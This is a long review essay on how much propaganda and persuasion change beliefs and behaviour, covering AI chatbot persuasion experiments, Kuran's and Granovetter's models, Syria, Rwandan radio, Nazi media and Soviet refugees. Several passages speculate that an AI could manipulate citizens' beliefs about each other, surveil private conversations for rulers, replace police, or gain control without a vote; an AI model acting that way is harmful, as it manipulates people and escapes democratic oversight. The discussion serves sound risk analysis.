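People can agree with an argument without acting on it. The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which had 14,779 participants in all, used a stricter test than asking people whether they would sign. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. Conversation with an AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

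Other kinds of behaviour changed less. In the first experiment, participants could give part of a cash bonus to the organisation, and the AI raised the average donation by 8 pence. It also made people click slightly more in a tedious task that earned the organisation money, but that effect depended on one petition, about child poverty.

The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies, such as appealing to emotion or getting people to plan when and how they would act. As in the first, the effects on opinion and on signing were not significantly correlated (0.18), but with only eight strategies to compare, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst way to get them to sign, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. An AI that could combine all the strategies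 raised it by 23.7 points. Somebody who wanted a population to sign, register or comply might therefore use different methods from somebody who wanted it to agree.

In the fourth and final experiment of their contest between AI and human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade participants to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. The researchers told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve in practice, a strategy from the petition experiments.

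Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, but most of the AI's lead came from larger gifts, which averaged about 13 pence more among those who donated. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the professional canvassers.

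The AI's effect was much larger than the 8 pence in the petition experiments, perhaps because the AI in those experiments was trying to get signatures rather than donations. Using real money makes it harder to argue that participants were only telling researchers what they wanted to hear, although no participant could give up more than a pound.

### Who agreed to talk

The participants in all these experiments were volunteers from online panels. Many came from Prolific, a website where people do research studies for money, and in the contest with human experts they earned about £12 an hour. Random assignment makes the comparison between AI and control groups fair among people who signed up, but it can't show how people who would never have signed up would respond.

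Hackenburg and colleagues' participants in 2025 could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, which is some evidence that they weren't continuing just for the money. In the 2026 contest, the AI's lead over humans appeared in 45 of 49 subgroups and in participants' first sessions, before they had any practice at such conversations. But everyone in those subgroups had chosen to take part. A referee in the *Peer Review File* suspected that people willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than most voters, and that distraction and cynicism would weaken the effect in a real campaign.

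Paying participants also prevents selective exposure, the first reason Klapper gave for campaigns converting so few opponents. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, Trump voters read several pro-Harris messages because researchers had assigned them to. Outside an experiment, they could have closed the window or asked a different AI.

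## The view that rulers need compliance, not converts

Some scholars argue that propaganda can keep a government in power while persuading hardly anyone, because it affects what people dare to do and what they expect others to do. If they are right, the poor record of mass persuasion is little comfort, because rulers would need only compliance.

### Hidden opposition

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly professing a view one doesn't privately hold, usually under pressure. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) used the idea to explain why some revolutions surprise everyone, even their leaders. In September 1977, 16 months before Iran's monarchy fell, the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure. Ruhollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who would replace him, predicted victory in public, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the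 Shah would survive. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

Kuran's model places every political order on a line from 0, the government's programme, to 1, the opposition's. A person privately prefers some point *x* and publicly supports some point *y*. She chooses *y* to make the following sum as large as possible:

$$V(y \mid x) = R(y) + N(y \mid x)$$

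*R* is the rewards and punishments that come with being known to support *y*, and each side can offer its supporters more as it grows. *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, which shrinks as *y* moves away from *x*. The formula leaves out whatever she would gain from a change of government, because she could not bring one about by speaking out alone. Someone who would benefit greatly from a revolution may therefore still praise the regime.

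In one of Kuran's numerical examples, a fifth of the population wants the opposition's whole programme. Kuran weights people by influence, so an army lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. At first nobody supports the opposition publicly, and each sympathiser does better by staying quiet as long as the others do. But if people expected more than 15 per cent to side with the opposition, its keenest sympathisers would speak out, milder ones would follow, and eventually everyone would change sides.

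In this model, growing discontent can make a revolution possible, but starting one takes a change in the rewards and punishments or in what people expect of each other. A government that has failed to win people over can therefore survive by keeping its opponents from learning how many they are.

The theory is hard to test because nobody can observe private preferences directly. What people say after a revolution is also unreliable, since they then have as much reason to say they always hated the old regime as they once had to praise it. Kuran himself notes that many of the Shah's supporters moved to Khomeini's camp as his victory looked increasingly likely.

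### One cautious person

A simpler model shows how much can depend on small differences between people. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before she will. Suppose ten people have thresholds for protesting of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first protests alone, the second joins her, then the third, until all ten are protesting. If the second person's threshold were two instead of one, the first would still protest, but nobody would join her.

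Granovetter's own example had 100 people in a square and a possible riot. He imagined newspapers describing one crowd as radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a demented troublemaker, although the two crowds differed by only one person. With ten people, the effect of a single step of extra caution depends on who takes it:

| Change | Thresholds | Protesters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
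| Ninth person waits for 9 instead of 8 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 9 | 8 |
| Second person waits for 2 instead of 1 | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| First person waits for 1 instead of 0 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 |

Each of the three changes raises the average threshold from 4.5 to 4.6. A researcher who measured only that average would report the same tiny effect each time.

The protest can end just as early even if nobody's threshold changes. The second person will stay at home if she never hears that the first is protesting, perhaps because television doesn't report it. Propaganda could therefore prevent resistance by misleading people about each other, even if it left their opinion of the government unchanged.

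For a large population, let *F*(*r*) be the share of people whose threshold is *r* or lower. If a share *r* is protesting now, the share protesting in the next period is

$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t)$$

and the protest stops growing when the two sides are equal. The ten-person example is unusually fragile because it has only one person at each threshold. If two people stood at each threshold from 0 to 4, making any one of them a step more cautious would stop nothing. A country of millions probably has fewer such gaps, although Granovetter also found paradoxical outcomes when thresholds followed a bell curve. The model can't show how often a small change is decisive, and a small change can start an uprising as easily as prevent one.

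### Acting "as if"

The political scientist Lisa Wedeen spent a total of two and a half years in Syria under Hafiz al-Asad, whom the official media praised as the nation's father and a "gallant knight". She wanted to know why a government would spend scarce resources on transparently phony rituals. In *Ambiguities after Asad*, Wedeen (2000) answered that the cult around Asad got people to act "as if" they revered him, without having to make them believe, and so taught them what they could safely say and do.

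In *Acting “As If”* (1998), Wedeen retells a story she heard from a friend of the soldier involved. A visiting officer ordered a regiment to recount their dreams of the night before. One soldier said he had climbed a ladder of fire to kiss the leader's image in the sky. Another had seen the leader crush the sun in his hand. Then the soldier Wedeen calls M said he had seen his mother as a prostitute in the officer's bedroom. He was beaten and discharged. M later explained that he had meant his country was a whore.

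The officer can hardly have believed that his men had such dreams, but he could see which of them would obey a ridiculous order. Wedeen argues that the absurdity helped, because a sillier performance showed more clearly that the regime could make most people obey most of the time. Similarly, passers-by who saw a portrait of President Asad in a shop window couldn't tell what the shopkeeper thought of him, but they could see that the shopkeeper complied.

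Syrians also joked about the cult, and the state tolerated some critical films and television comedies. When people laughed together at a joke, they discovered that others didn't believe either. In Kuran's model, such a discovery can bring down a government. Wedeen agrees that laughter made people less isolated, but she thinks it could also strengthen the cult, because it reminded everyone that they were all obeying against their will. Knowing that your neighbours share your opinion may not be enough to make you protest, because you also have to expect them to join you.

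Private disbelief and public pretence may be harder to separate than this suggests. According to MERIP's *Ambivalence and Desire in Revolutionary Syria* (2020), a review of Wedeen's later book on Syria, she came to stress that ideology also "works through seduction", helping people to contain or disavow the contradictions they live with.

### A show of strength

Abandoned Footnotes (2015), an academic's blog, contrasts the usual view of propaganda as indoctrination with the view that it is signalling, and introduces a study of China that supports the second. In that study, *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), the political scientist Haifeng Huang argued that a government shows its strength by making everyone sit through the same message. A weak government couldn't do this, so citizens can learn that their government is strong even if they think the message is nonsense. The gazelle in Mercier's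 example convinces wild dogs of its fitness in the same way, by leaping as a weak gazelle couldn't.

Huang surveyed students at a Chinese university, where political education courses are compulsory. UC Merced's *Study*, an article from his own university, reports that the courses generally didn't persuade the students. Students with more exposure to the courses were no more satisfied with the system of government, but they were more likely to think the state was good at keeping control and less willing to take part in dissent.

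A survey like this can't establish that the courses caused the difference, since students who pay attention in compulsory classes may already be more cautious people. Huang's later experiment, reported in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, deals with that problem better. Huang showed people crude messages from a current Chinese propaganda campaign. The messages worsened their opinion of the regime and made them less willing to protest.

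People in China may hide their real views when a researcher asks about protest. But fear alone should also have made participants less critical of the regime, and they became more critical. Huang measured only what people said they would do. He also thinks that this kind of propaganda harms a government in the long run by using up goodwill it may need when its control weakens.

Huang and Cruz (2022), in *Propaganda, Presumed Influence, and Collective Protest*, tested the idea that people react to the effect they think propaganda has on others. Their experiment suggests that propaganda can control dissent better by influencing how people see their fellow citizens than by targeting their own views. A person who finds a broadcast laughable may still stay at home because she thinks her neighbours believed it and so, as in the ten-person example, doesn't expect the second protester to come.

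### Hate radio in Rwanda

Propaganda can also prompt a sympathetic minority to act, and they may then draw in others. In 1994, Hutu extremists who had taken over Rwanda's government organised a genocide that killed at least 500,000 of the Tutsi minority. Presenters on RTLM, a radio station that Hutu hardliners had founded the year before, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them.

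Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much of the violence RTLM caused. Rwanda is so hilly that whether a village could receive the station often depended on whether a hilltop happened to block the signal. He compared villages within the same commune, a local administrative area, and adjusted for their altitude and distance from the transmitters. He measured participation by the number of people local courts later prosecuted, about 510,000 nationwide.

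Full radio coverage raised the number of people prosecuted by an estimated 62 to 69 per cent compared with no coverage. Few villages had near-full coverage, so the national effect was smaller, at about 51,000 participants, or 10 per cent of the total. Coverage by the state station, Radio Rwanda, which was much less extreme, had no detectable effect. This makes it unlikely that villages with good reception were more violent for other reasons, or that their courts prosecuted people more readily.

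RTLM's effect was much larger on organised militias than on other civilians. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes 29 per cent of militia participation to the station, or about 22,000 people, compared with 6.5 per cent of participation by other civilians. Only about 6,000 of those 22,000 joined because their own village had reception, while the other 16,000 joined because people in neighbouring villages could hear the station. Militia violence seemed to rise sharply only once a large share of a village had reception, as a threshold model would predict, though the margins of error are wide.

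The political scientist Scott Straus had already questioned the common belief that radio drove the genocide. *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* reports his 2002 survey of 210 confessed and sentenced perpetrators, sampled at random in 15 prisons. About 85 per cent of those who answered said that radio had not led them to take part, and none named it as the main reason. Most said someone had recruited them face to face, usually a local official or a group of violent men going from house to house. Straus adds that most of the killing happened before early May, while most of the inflammatory broadcasts on record date from mid-May or later.

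These findings conflict less than they seem to. A man whose neighbour recruited him would truthfully say that radio didn't lead him to join, even if the neighbour had been acting on a broadcast. Yanagizawa-Drott uses Straus's interviews to explain how the violence spread between villages, and Straus accepts that radio had a marginal but real effect. The minority who said radio had incited them committed more violence and were more likely to be leaders. Straus can't tell whether the station made them more extreme or extreme men chose to listen, but either way it reached people who were useful to the organisers. It also made clear to everyone else who now held power.

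Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that Yanagizawa-Drott measured where people could receive the station, not whether they listened. Africans in comparable rural areas carried radios to the fields and listened together in public places. One Rwandan militiaman listened to the radio on the roof of his shop in the mornings, then told people what he had heard. Danning also found that reception data didn't improve predictions of how many people joined the genocide in villages left out of the calculation.

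Both points are reasons for caution about the 10 per cent figure. But if people in villages with poor reception heard the broadcasts anyway, comparing villages would usually understate the station's influence. An effect of this size could also be real even if it helped little in predicting what happened in any one village.

### How much depended on force

None of these cases shows propaganda working without coercion behind it. Asad's posters began to spread after his coup in 1970, but Wedeen dates the cult's use for everyday discipline to the years after 1982, when the regime crushed the Muslim Brotherhood in Hama. Imprisonment and torture declined in the 1990s, and in her words the cult had "displaced, although not replaced" them. The cult let the government use less violence, probably because people remembered the violence it had already used. When mass protests broke out in 2011, Asad's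 son and successor responded with gunfire, and a long civil war followed.

In Rwanda, militias and the army killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide, so listeners had reason to believe threats against anyone who refused to join. The same government and army backed the killing in villages with and without radio reception. The 10 per cent figure therefore estimates what radio added to a campaign of state violence, and it can't show what the same broadcasts would have done if refusing had been safe.

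Huang's theory has a similar limit, since a show of strength deters people only while they believe the strength is real. In Kuran's model, too, people stay silent only as long as they would suffer for speaking out. If the punishments become mild enough, the angriest people speak out even though they expect nobody to join them, and others may then follow. Police reports and informers, including the ordinary Germans who denounced neighbours under the Nazis, helped to keep speaking out dangerous.

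Rulers can deter opposition without imprisoning people. Wedeen expected that Syria might slowly move towards what she called market mechanisms of social control, such as firing workers who perform poorly and rewarding people for competing with potential allies. Rulers could use an AI system that decided who got jobs, loans or medical treatment to penalize opponents, and people might censor themselves merely because they suspected that it was monitoring them.

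An AI ruler that did use force might need less propaganda than a human one. Human dictators depend on soldiers and police who can change sides, and whose loyalty matters greatly in Kuran's calculation. Before the Russian Revolution of February 1917, observers thought the Tsar was safe because they believed the army was loyal. If AI systems did the policing, as part of the wider replacement of human labour that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the government would no longer include the people best placed to bring it down.

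AI could also change what people know about each other. A system that talked with millions of citizens could tell each of them that the rest were content, and Huang and Cruz's results suggest that this might work better than praising the government. In Kuran's account, rulers don't know how many people secretly oppose them any more than anyone else does, which is why revolutions take them by surprise. A ruler who could read people's private conversations with AI might find out, and could make concessions or arrests before a protest spread. Nobody has tested either possibility, and people who learned that their conversations were being read might start lying to the AI as well.

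All of this is more about how rulers keep power than how they gain it. Kuran defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot. According to Mounk's interview with him, people dislike hiding their views, and a secret ballot lets them stop at no risk. As long as people could vote secretly on how much authority to give AI systems, fear of their neighbours would have little effect, and anyone who wanted voters to grant that authority would need a majority that actually favoured it. An AI system that gained control without a vote, whether by force or through the gradual loss of human influence, would not need that majority.

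## What Nazi radio, rallies and schooling changed

In August 1933 Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, said that his party could not have taken power, or used it the way it did, without radio. Historians have never agreed about whether he was right. The question also motivated the research on minimal effects. According to *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018), Lazarsfeld, a refugee, began his Erie County study after observing the influence that Hitler's propaganda seemed to have. Economists and political scientists have since used German voting records and surveys to test whether Nazi propaganda converted people.

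### Radio before and after Hitler became chancellor

German radio was deliberately apolitical before 1929. That year the Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum against the reparations Germany owed after the First World War, and the government used the radio to campaign against the referendum. For the next three years, political broadcasts favoured the governments of the Weimar Republic, the democracy founded in 1919. Nazi politicians spoke on air only four times between 1923 and January 1933. On 30 January 1933, President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor, and the Nazis took over the stations. In the five weeks before the election of 5 March, Nazi officials made 28 broadcasts and kept every party except their coalition partner off the air. Hitler, who had never had access to the radio before, spoke 16 times.

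Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used these changes to estimate radio's effect on the Nazi vote. They compared places with better and worse reception, as Yanagizawa-Drott did in Rwanda. Comparing listeners with non-listeners would have been misleading because radio owners tended to be richer and more urban than other Germans. They calculated the signal strength in each of 958 districts from the position and power of the transmitters and the terrain in between. More households paid for a radio subscription where the signal was stronger.

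Much of Germany is too flat for hills alone to provide a good comparison, so the researchers also had to rely on distance from the transmitters. These stood in or near big cities, where people voted differently regardless of radio. The researchers therefore compared districts within the same region and adjusted for population, distance to the nearest city, religion, occupations and votes in 1924, when few people had a radio. As a check, they tested for effects on elections held before political broadcasting began, where they should have found none. Of 120 such tests, ten passed the loosest commonly used threshold for statistical significance, which is about what chance would produce.

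The table gives the estimated effect of a difference of 8.2 percentage points in the share of households with a subscription.

| Election | Political content of radio | Nazi vote in districts with more radio |
|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | Almost none | No detectable difference |
| September 1930 | Pro-government, no Nazi speakers | Grew by 1.8 points less |
| March 1933 | Pro-Nazi, almost no opponents | Grew by 1.0 point more |

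Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the Nazis' national vote share would have been about 22 per cent instead of 18 in 1930, and 41.0 per cent instead of 43.9 in March 1933.

The change of direction is the best evidence that the broadcasts themselves mattered. In March 1933 the party grew faster in districts with good reception, where it had previously grown more slowly. Reception had hardly changed over the winter, so if people there had simply disliked the Nazis for other reasons, the slower growth should have continued. But the party may have had more voters left to win in those districts, with or without radio.

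The researchers also calculated persuasion rates, the share of listeners who changed their behaviour because of what they heard. Assuming four voters listened per radio subscription, the rate was 36.8 per cent for the government's message against extremist parties in 1930 and 9.8 per cent for the Nazis' message in 1933. The Nazis' task was harder in some ways. They needed people to vote for them, while a listener could follow the government's advice by voting for any of several parties or staying at home. The Nazis also had less time, and they aimed their campaign mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio.

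A persuasion rate of 36.8 per cent is very high compared with the results of American campaigns. One reason may be that the Nazis could not reply on air. Another is that the party had won less than 3 per cent of the vote in 1928, so most of the people it hoped to win over in 1930 had no long-standing attachment to it. Klapper had made exceptions for both unopposed propaganda and new issues.

These estimates contradict Goebbels's account of how his party rose. The Nazis became the largest party in July 1932, with 37 per cent of the vote, while their opponents mostly controlled radio. Radio contributed to the March 1933 election result, but Hitler was already chancellor.

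The estimate for 1933 also combines the effect of putting Nazi speakers on the radio with the effect of removing nearly everyone else. For the same difference in radio ownership, the Nazis gained little more than half as much in 1933 as they had lost because of radio in 1930. Much of that gain may therefore have come from voters whom earlier broadcasts had kept away from the party, and who stopped hearing the case against it. A government that controls a channel can benefit from it without being especially persuasive, because it can take its critics off the air.

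### New members, informers and letter-writers

Radio also seems to have helped the party recruit. Districts with better reception had significantly more new members than others between February and May 1933, but not in 1932. Adena and colleagues estimate that 58 per cent of those who joined in the first months of Nazi broadcasting did so because of radio. So many people applied that the party stopped accepting new members in May.

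Elections under the dictatorship reveal little about what people thought, so for the later 1930s the researchers turned to hostile acts against Jews. They used the number of Jews deported from each city up to 1942. Before deportation became systematic, it reflected the hostility of local officials and of neighbours who denounced people to the Gestapo, the secret police. They also used the number of antisemitic letters that people sent to *Der Stürmer*, a Nazi newspaper.

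Cities where the signal was one standard deviation stronger had 21 per cent more deportations and 22 per cent more letters. The average city had 11.7 deportations and 1.76 letters, so this amounts to two or three more people deported per city and about two more letters for every five cities. A few zealous residents could have produced increases of this size even if nobody else's opinion had changed. Radio had no clear effect on attacks on synagogues during the pogrom of November 1938, perhaps because party officials organised most of that violence.

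Radio's effects varied widely between cities. During the Black Death of 1348–50, people in many German towns attacked the local Jews. Adena and colleagues used these pogroms as a sign of old local antisemitism, and looked only at cities that had a Jewish community at the time. In cities with a medieval pogrom, radio's effect on deportations and letters was 2.6 to 3.8 times as large as in the average city. In cities without one, the same improvement in reception instead reduced deportations by 28 per cent and letters by 45 per cent.

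A pogrom six centuries earlier is a very indirect measure of what people believed in 1937. A more recent measure, the vote for an extreme-right party in 1924, gave a partly similar result. Radio affected deportations about twice as much in places where that vote was one standard deviation above average. But in the quarter of places where the vote was lowest, radio typically had no effect rather than a negative one. The evidence that propaganda worked best where people already agreed with it is therefore stronger than the evidence that it backfired elsewhere.

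Adena and colleagues conclude that the broadcasts changed at least some listeners' attitudes, either towards the regime's view or away from it. The negative effect, if it is real, supports this conclusion. Radio could have encouraged denunciations without changing anyone's mind, by telling people that the authorities would welcome them, but then it should have had little effect on people who disliked the message. It would have given them no obvious reason to denounce fewer Jews.

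### Hitler's speeches and the marches through Hamburg

Before 1933 the Nazis had little access to radio, and Hitler's speeches were their main campaign tool. In 1925, Bavaria and many other German states banned him from speaking in public. After Bavaria lifted its ban in March 1927, he made 455 public appearances in six years, with a total attendance that Selb and Munzert estimate at 4.5 million or more. He used loudspeakers and, from April 1932, an aeroplane. His campaign was far larger than those of his rivals, so if speeches can ever win large numbers of votes, his should have.

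Selb and Munzert tested this by comparing how the Nazi vote changed in counties where Hitler had spoken and counties where he had not. He tended to speak in populous areas, where the party was usually gaining fewer votes anyway, so a simple comparison would have made his speeches look less effective than they were. To correct for this, Selb and Munzert estimated how likely he was to visit each county from its population, previous election results, distance to an airfield and several other facts. They then paired each county he visited with an unvisited one that had been about equally likely to get a visit. They left out the close neighbours of visited counties, since people there could have travelled to hear him.

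Most of the estimated effects of Hitler's campaign appearances were within one percentage point of zero. Larger crowds and repeated visits made no clear difference. Between September 1930 and July 1932, when the Nazis doubled their share of the vote, they gained slightly less in the counties he had visited than in matched counties he had not. His appearances before the 1930 election did reduce turnout by 2.4 points, which mainly hurt the Communists. Selb and Munzert think this may be due to Nazi violence against opponents around such events.

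The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. Hindenburg, the incumbent, limited the campaign to six days and did not take part, while Hitler flew around the country and made 21 appearances. According to IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't the Deciding Factor in Nazi Party Rise*, the speeches gained him one or two percentage points in the areas where he spoke, but he still lost by 16 points. The campaign was unusually one-sided, and people voted before any effect had much time to fade.

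This method can detect only local effects, so it would have missed any rise in support for Hitler that reports of the speeches produced equally across the country. Selb and Munzert doubt that this happened on a large scale, because the Nazis' national newspaper sold few copies and other media were mostly hostile. The estimates also measure only what a speech added to the party's other campaigning, so they don't show that the other campaigning was useless.

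*Going Viral* (Caprettini, Caesmann and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer effect from marches. In April 1932 the Nazis held two marches through Hamburg, with 13,000 participants. The researchers took the routes from police records and compared 622 voting precincts over six elections. The Nazi vote rose by almost 2 percentage points more along the routes than in the least exposed parts of the city.

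The marches increased the number of precincts with very high Nazi support, but they also seem to have driven voters away where support was low. County averages, like those Selb and Munzert used, could hide these opposite effects. The effects also spread to parts of Hamburg that the marchers never entered. Caprettini and colleagues inferred which neighbourhoods had close social ties from whether their deaths in the 1918 influenza epidemic rose at similar times. Neighbourhoods with ties to the route later moved towards the Nazis too. This indirect influence accounted for up to half of the total effect and lasted for at least a year.

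Selective exposure may help explain why marches were more effective than speeches. People chose whether to hear Hitler, and many of those who went were probably supporters already. A march passed the homes of people who would never have gone to a speech. But these were two marches in one city, and the party had only just resumed them after a ban, so they may have had more effect than later ones.

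### Children who went to Nazi schools

*Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) examined people who, unlike adults in 1933, had not grown up hearing other views. Nazi schools taught racial ideology throughout the curriculum, and children had to join the Hitler Youth, whose official training handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to race. In surveys in 1996 and 2006, a representative sample of Germans answered seven questions about Jews. Voigtländer and Voth analysed the answers of about 5,300 respondents with German parents and grandparents in 264 towns and cities.

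Respondents counted as "committed" antisemites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions. One question was whether Jews were partly responsible for their own persecution. About 4 per cent of all respondents qualified, compared with about 10 per cent of those born in the 1930s. After adjustment for education, sex and other differences, people born in that decade were 5.8 percentage points more likely to qualify than people born earlier or later. They also gave more hostile answers on average, so the result doesn't depend only on a few extremists.

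Some details are puzzling. A child born in 1939 was only six when the regime fell, though a former Hitler Youth leader recalled that indoctrination had begun at five or six. Men born in the 1920s spent longer under Nazi teaching but, unlike women of the same age, were not especially likely to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth think that many of the most fanatical men had volunteered for the Waffen-SS, the military branch of the SS, which had very high casualties. In support, they found that in places with more antisemitic activity, fewer men of that generation survived to be surveyed.

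The researchers attribute the difference mainly to schools and the Hitler Youth. They reached this conclusion partly by elimination, because every German child was supposed to attend both, which left no comparable group without them. Radio, cinema and party organisation did vary from town to town, but none of them predicted how much more antisemitic the generation had become. The radio result may not conflict with Adena and colleagues' findings, because the outcomes are very different. Broadcasts could have encouraged adults to denounce their neighbours in 1938 without adding much to what a child heard at school every day.

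The bombing, defeat and occupation these children lived through could also have shaped them. Their parents may have influenced them too, since antisemitic parents could speak more freely under the Nazis. But few of the adults in other studies had as much exposure to a single view, or as little chance to compare it with anything else. A child who learned about politics from the same AI tutor for ten years might be more like these pupils than like the British adults who argued with an AI for nine minutes.

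### What the regime's informers reported

Historians can learn little from votes and surveys about everyday opinion in the years between, so they rely on reports by two opposing groups. By 1939 the SD, the security service of the SS, had an estimated 3,000 full-time officials and 50,000 part-time agents, who reported on conversations they had heard. The exiled leadership of the Social Democrats, the main party of the German left, received similar reports from secret contacts in Germany between 1934 and 1940. Both sources require caution because people guarded what they said in public, and an exiled opposition had reason to hope for signs of discontent.

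The historian Ian Kershaw used such sources to judge the propaganda's results in a 1983 essay, *How Effective Was Nazi Propaganda?* He objected that most studies had assumed it succeeded. Welch's *Nazi Propaganda and the Volksgemeinschaft* draws on that essay to conclude that propaganda generally worked better when it reinforced existing values and prejudices than when it tried to create new ones or met resistance.

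On this view, the regime's greatest failure was in creating a *Volksgemeinschaft*, or "people's community", which was supposed to replace class and religious loyalties with a feeling of national unity. Newsreels showed happy workers on cheap cruises, and posters advertised a radio and a car for everyone. Class divisions remained, and Germans were still aware of them. Industrial workers and Catholics were especially resistant.

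Welch accepts most of this but thinks it underrates what the regime achieved. Many workers still doubted that class had disappeared, but the government's economic and welfare policies impressed them, and they cooperated when it suited them. Propaganda, welfare and the threat of violence together produced what Welch calls "passive" support. The leadership took care to preserve this support. Goebbels regularly read the reports on public opinion, and Hitler was determined to avoid raising food prices because he feared becoming unpopular.

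According to a review on the website PHDN, Welch similarly argued that propaganda against Jews created apathy and indifference more than hatred. This is compatible with the small number of extra deportations that Adena and colleagues attribute to radio in each city. The regime needed some people to inform on their neighbours and most others only to do nothing.

### Reinforcement or conversion

Much of this evidence supports the view that propaganda reinforces existing beliefs. Nazi radio had its strongest effects where antisemitism was long established, and Kershaw reached a similar conclusion from opinion reports. Mercier also uses the German evidence to argue that propaganda depends on what its audience already believes. Indoctrinating children, too, worked better where antisemitism predated the Nazis. Voigtländer and Voth found that people born in the 1930s were most antisemitic in towns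 that had voted for antisemitic parties between 1890 and 1912.

But their estimates also show an effect where there was apparently little to reinforce. Let *v* be the share of a town's vote that antisemitic parties won in that earlier period. The extra share of committed antisemites among people born in the 1930s was then roughly

$$0.043 + 0.40\,v$$

In a town where these parties had won 10 per cent, the increase was about 8 percentage points. Where they had won nothing, it was about 4 points, from a low starting level. The calculation counts the absence of an antisemitic candidate as zero votes, so some of those towns may still have had many antisemites. Even so, it would be hard to explain the whole increase by prejudices the towns already had. "Reinforcement" also does not describe the effect on a six-year-old well, because a child that young has few political views to reinforce. The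 child may have acquired for the first time a prejudice that parents and neighbours already held.

The election of March 1933 is harder to classify. Some people who had not voted Nazi in November did so four months later, and radio appears to have caused part of that change. These voters may have been committed democrats who changed sides or nationalists who moved from one right-wing party to another, and district totals can't distinguish the two. In either case, a change of about 3 percentage points in the national vote was too small to transform public opinion, though large enough to matter in a close contest.

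### Belief, opportunism and fear

People can vote for a party, join it or denounce others out of belief, hope of gain or fear. The election came after the government had suspended most civil liberties, arrested the Communist leaders and attacked Social Democrats' meetings. Those measures applied across Germany, so they don't by themselves explain why the Nazis gained more where radio reception was better. But people with radios also heard more directly that Hitler was now in charge. Some may have voted for him because they thought he was right, and others because he looked likely to win or because opposing him had become dangerous.

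New party members had even more reason to be opportunistic, because the party was taking over every local government in the country and membership could help them get or keep a job. Radio might have persuaded listeners that the Nazis deserved to rule, or only that they would rule. Adena and colleagues' figure of 58 per cent would include listeners persuaded of either.

Denunciations are also hard to interpret, because an informer might have hated Jews, wanted a neighbour's flat or hoped to prove his own loyalty. Radio seems to have reduced deportations in some cities, which suggests that beliefs played a part but doesn't show how large it was.

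The surveys of 1996 and 2006 give the clearest evidence of sincere belief. By then the respondents lived in a democracy, where nobody rewarded antisemitism or punished people for rejecting it, and some probably hid their hostility to Jews rather than faking it. So the best evidence that the Nazis changed private beliefs concerns people they reached as children. For adults, there is better evidence that propaganda changed what some of them did than that it changed what they believed.

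## What Soviet and other state media changed

The Nazis had twelve years to form a generation, and the Soviet Communist Party had about seventy. By the 1970s nearly everyone in the Soviet Union had gone through Soviet schools, so if propaganda works best on children, the country should have been full of believers. The party also kept expanding its propaganda. According to *The Challenges to Social Control in Brezhnev’s Soviet Union, 1964-1982*, from 1964 every new flat had to have a radio, and the number of television sets roughly tripled between 1967 and 1981, to 75 million. The regime had over a million propagandists in the late 1960s and twice as many by the mid-1980s.

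### Refugees from Stalin's rule

Nobody could carry out independent surveys in Stalin's Soviet Union, so in 1950 and 1951 the Harvard Project on the Soviet Social System interviewed more than 3,000 Soviet refugees in Europe and the United States. MIT Libraries' *Year 99* (2011) describes *The Soviet Citizen* (1959), by Alex Inkeles and Raymond Bauer, as the project's main product.

The Harvard Crimson's *A Scholars' Examination of the Soviet System* summarises an earlier book from the project. The refugees expressed "intense hatred" for the country's rulers and for the Communist Party. They resented the secret police most, followed by the collective farms, which had replaced private farming around 1930. Peasants longed to have private farms again, and townspeople disliked the collective farms too. Years of favourable publicity had therefore failed to convince people who lived with the results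 of one of the regime's central policies.

The youngest refugees took for granted many hardships, and a degree of political interference in daily life, that their elders resented. This was closer to acquiescence than to conversion, but it meant the regime had less to justify to them.

Scholars usually say that support for state welfare and public ownership of industry did take hold, even among people who hated the party. It is hard to know how much propaganda contributed. A worker who had seen a doctor for free had a reason to like state medicine, whatever the newspapers said.

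The refugees were not typical Soviet citizens. The Germans had taken most of them out of the country as prisoners of war or workers, and they had then decided not to go home. Millar (1984), in *Politics, Work and Daily Life in the USSR*, adds that the war had disrupted most of their lives ten or more years before the interviews, and that all hoped to be allowed to stay in the West. They therefore had a motive to tell Americans how much they hated communism. Their hostility is weak evidence of how common such hostility was at home, but their approval of some Soviet institutions is more believable, because they had nothing to gain by it.

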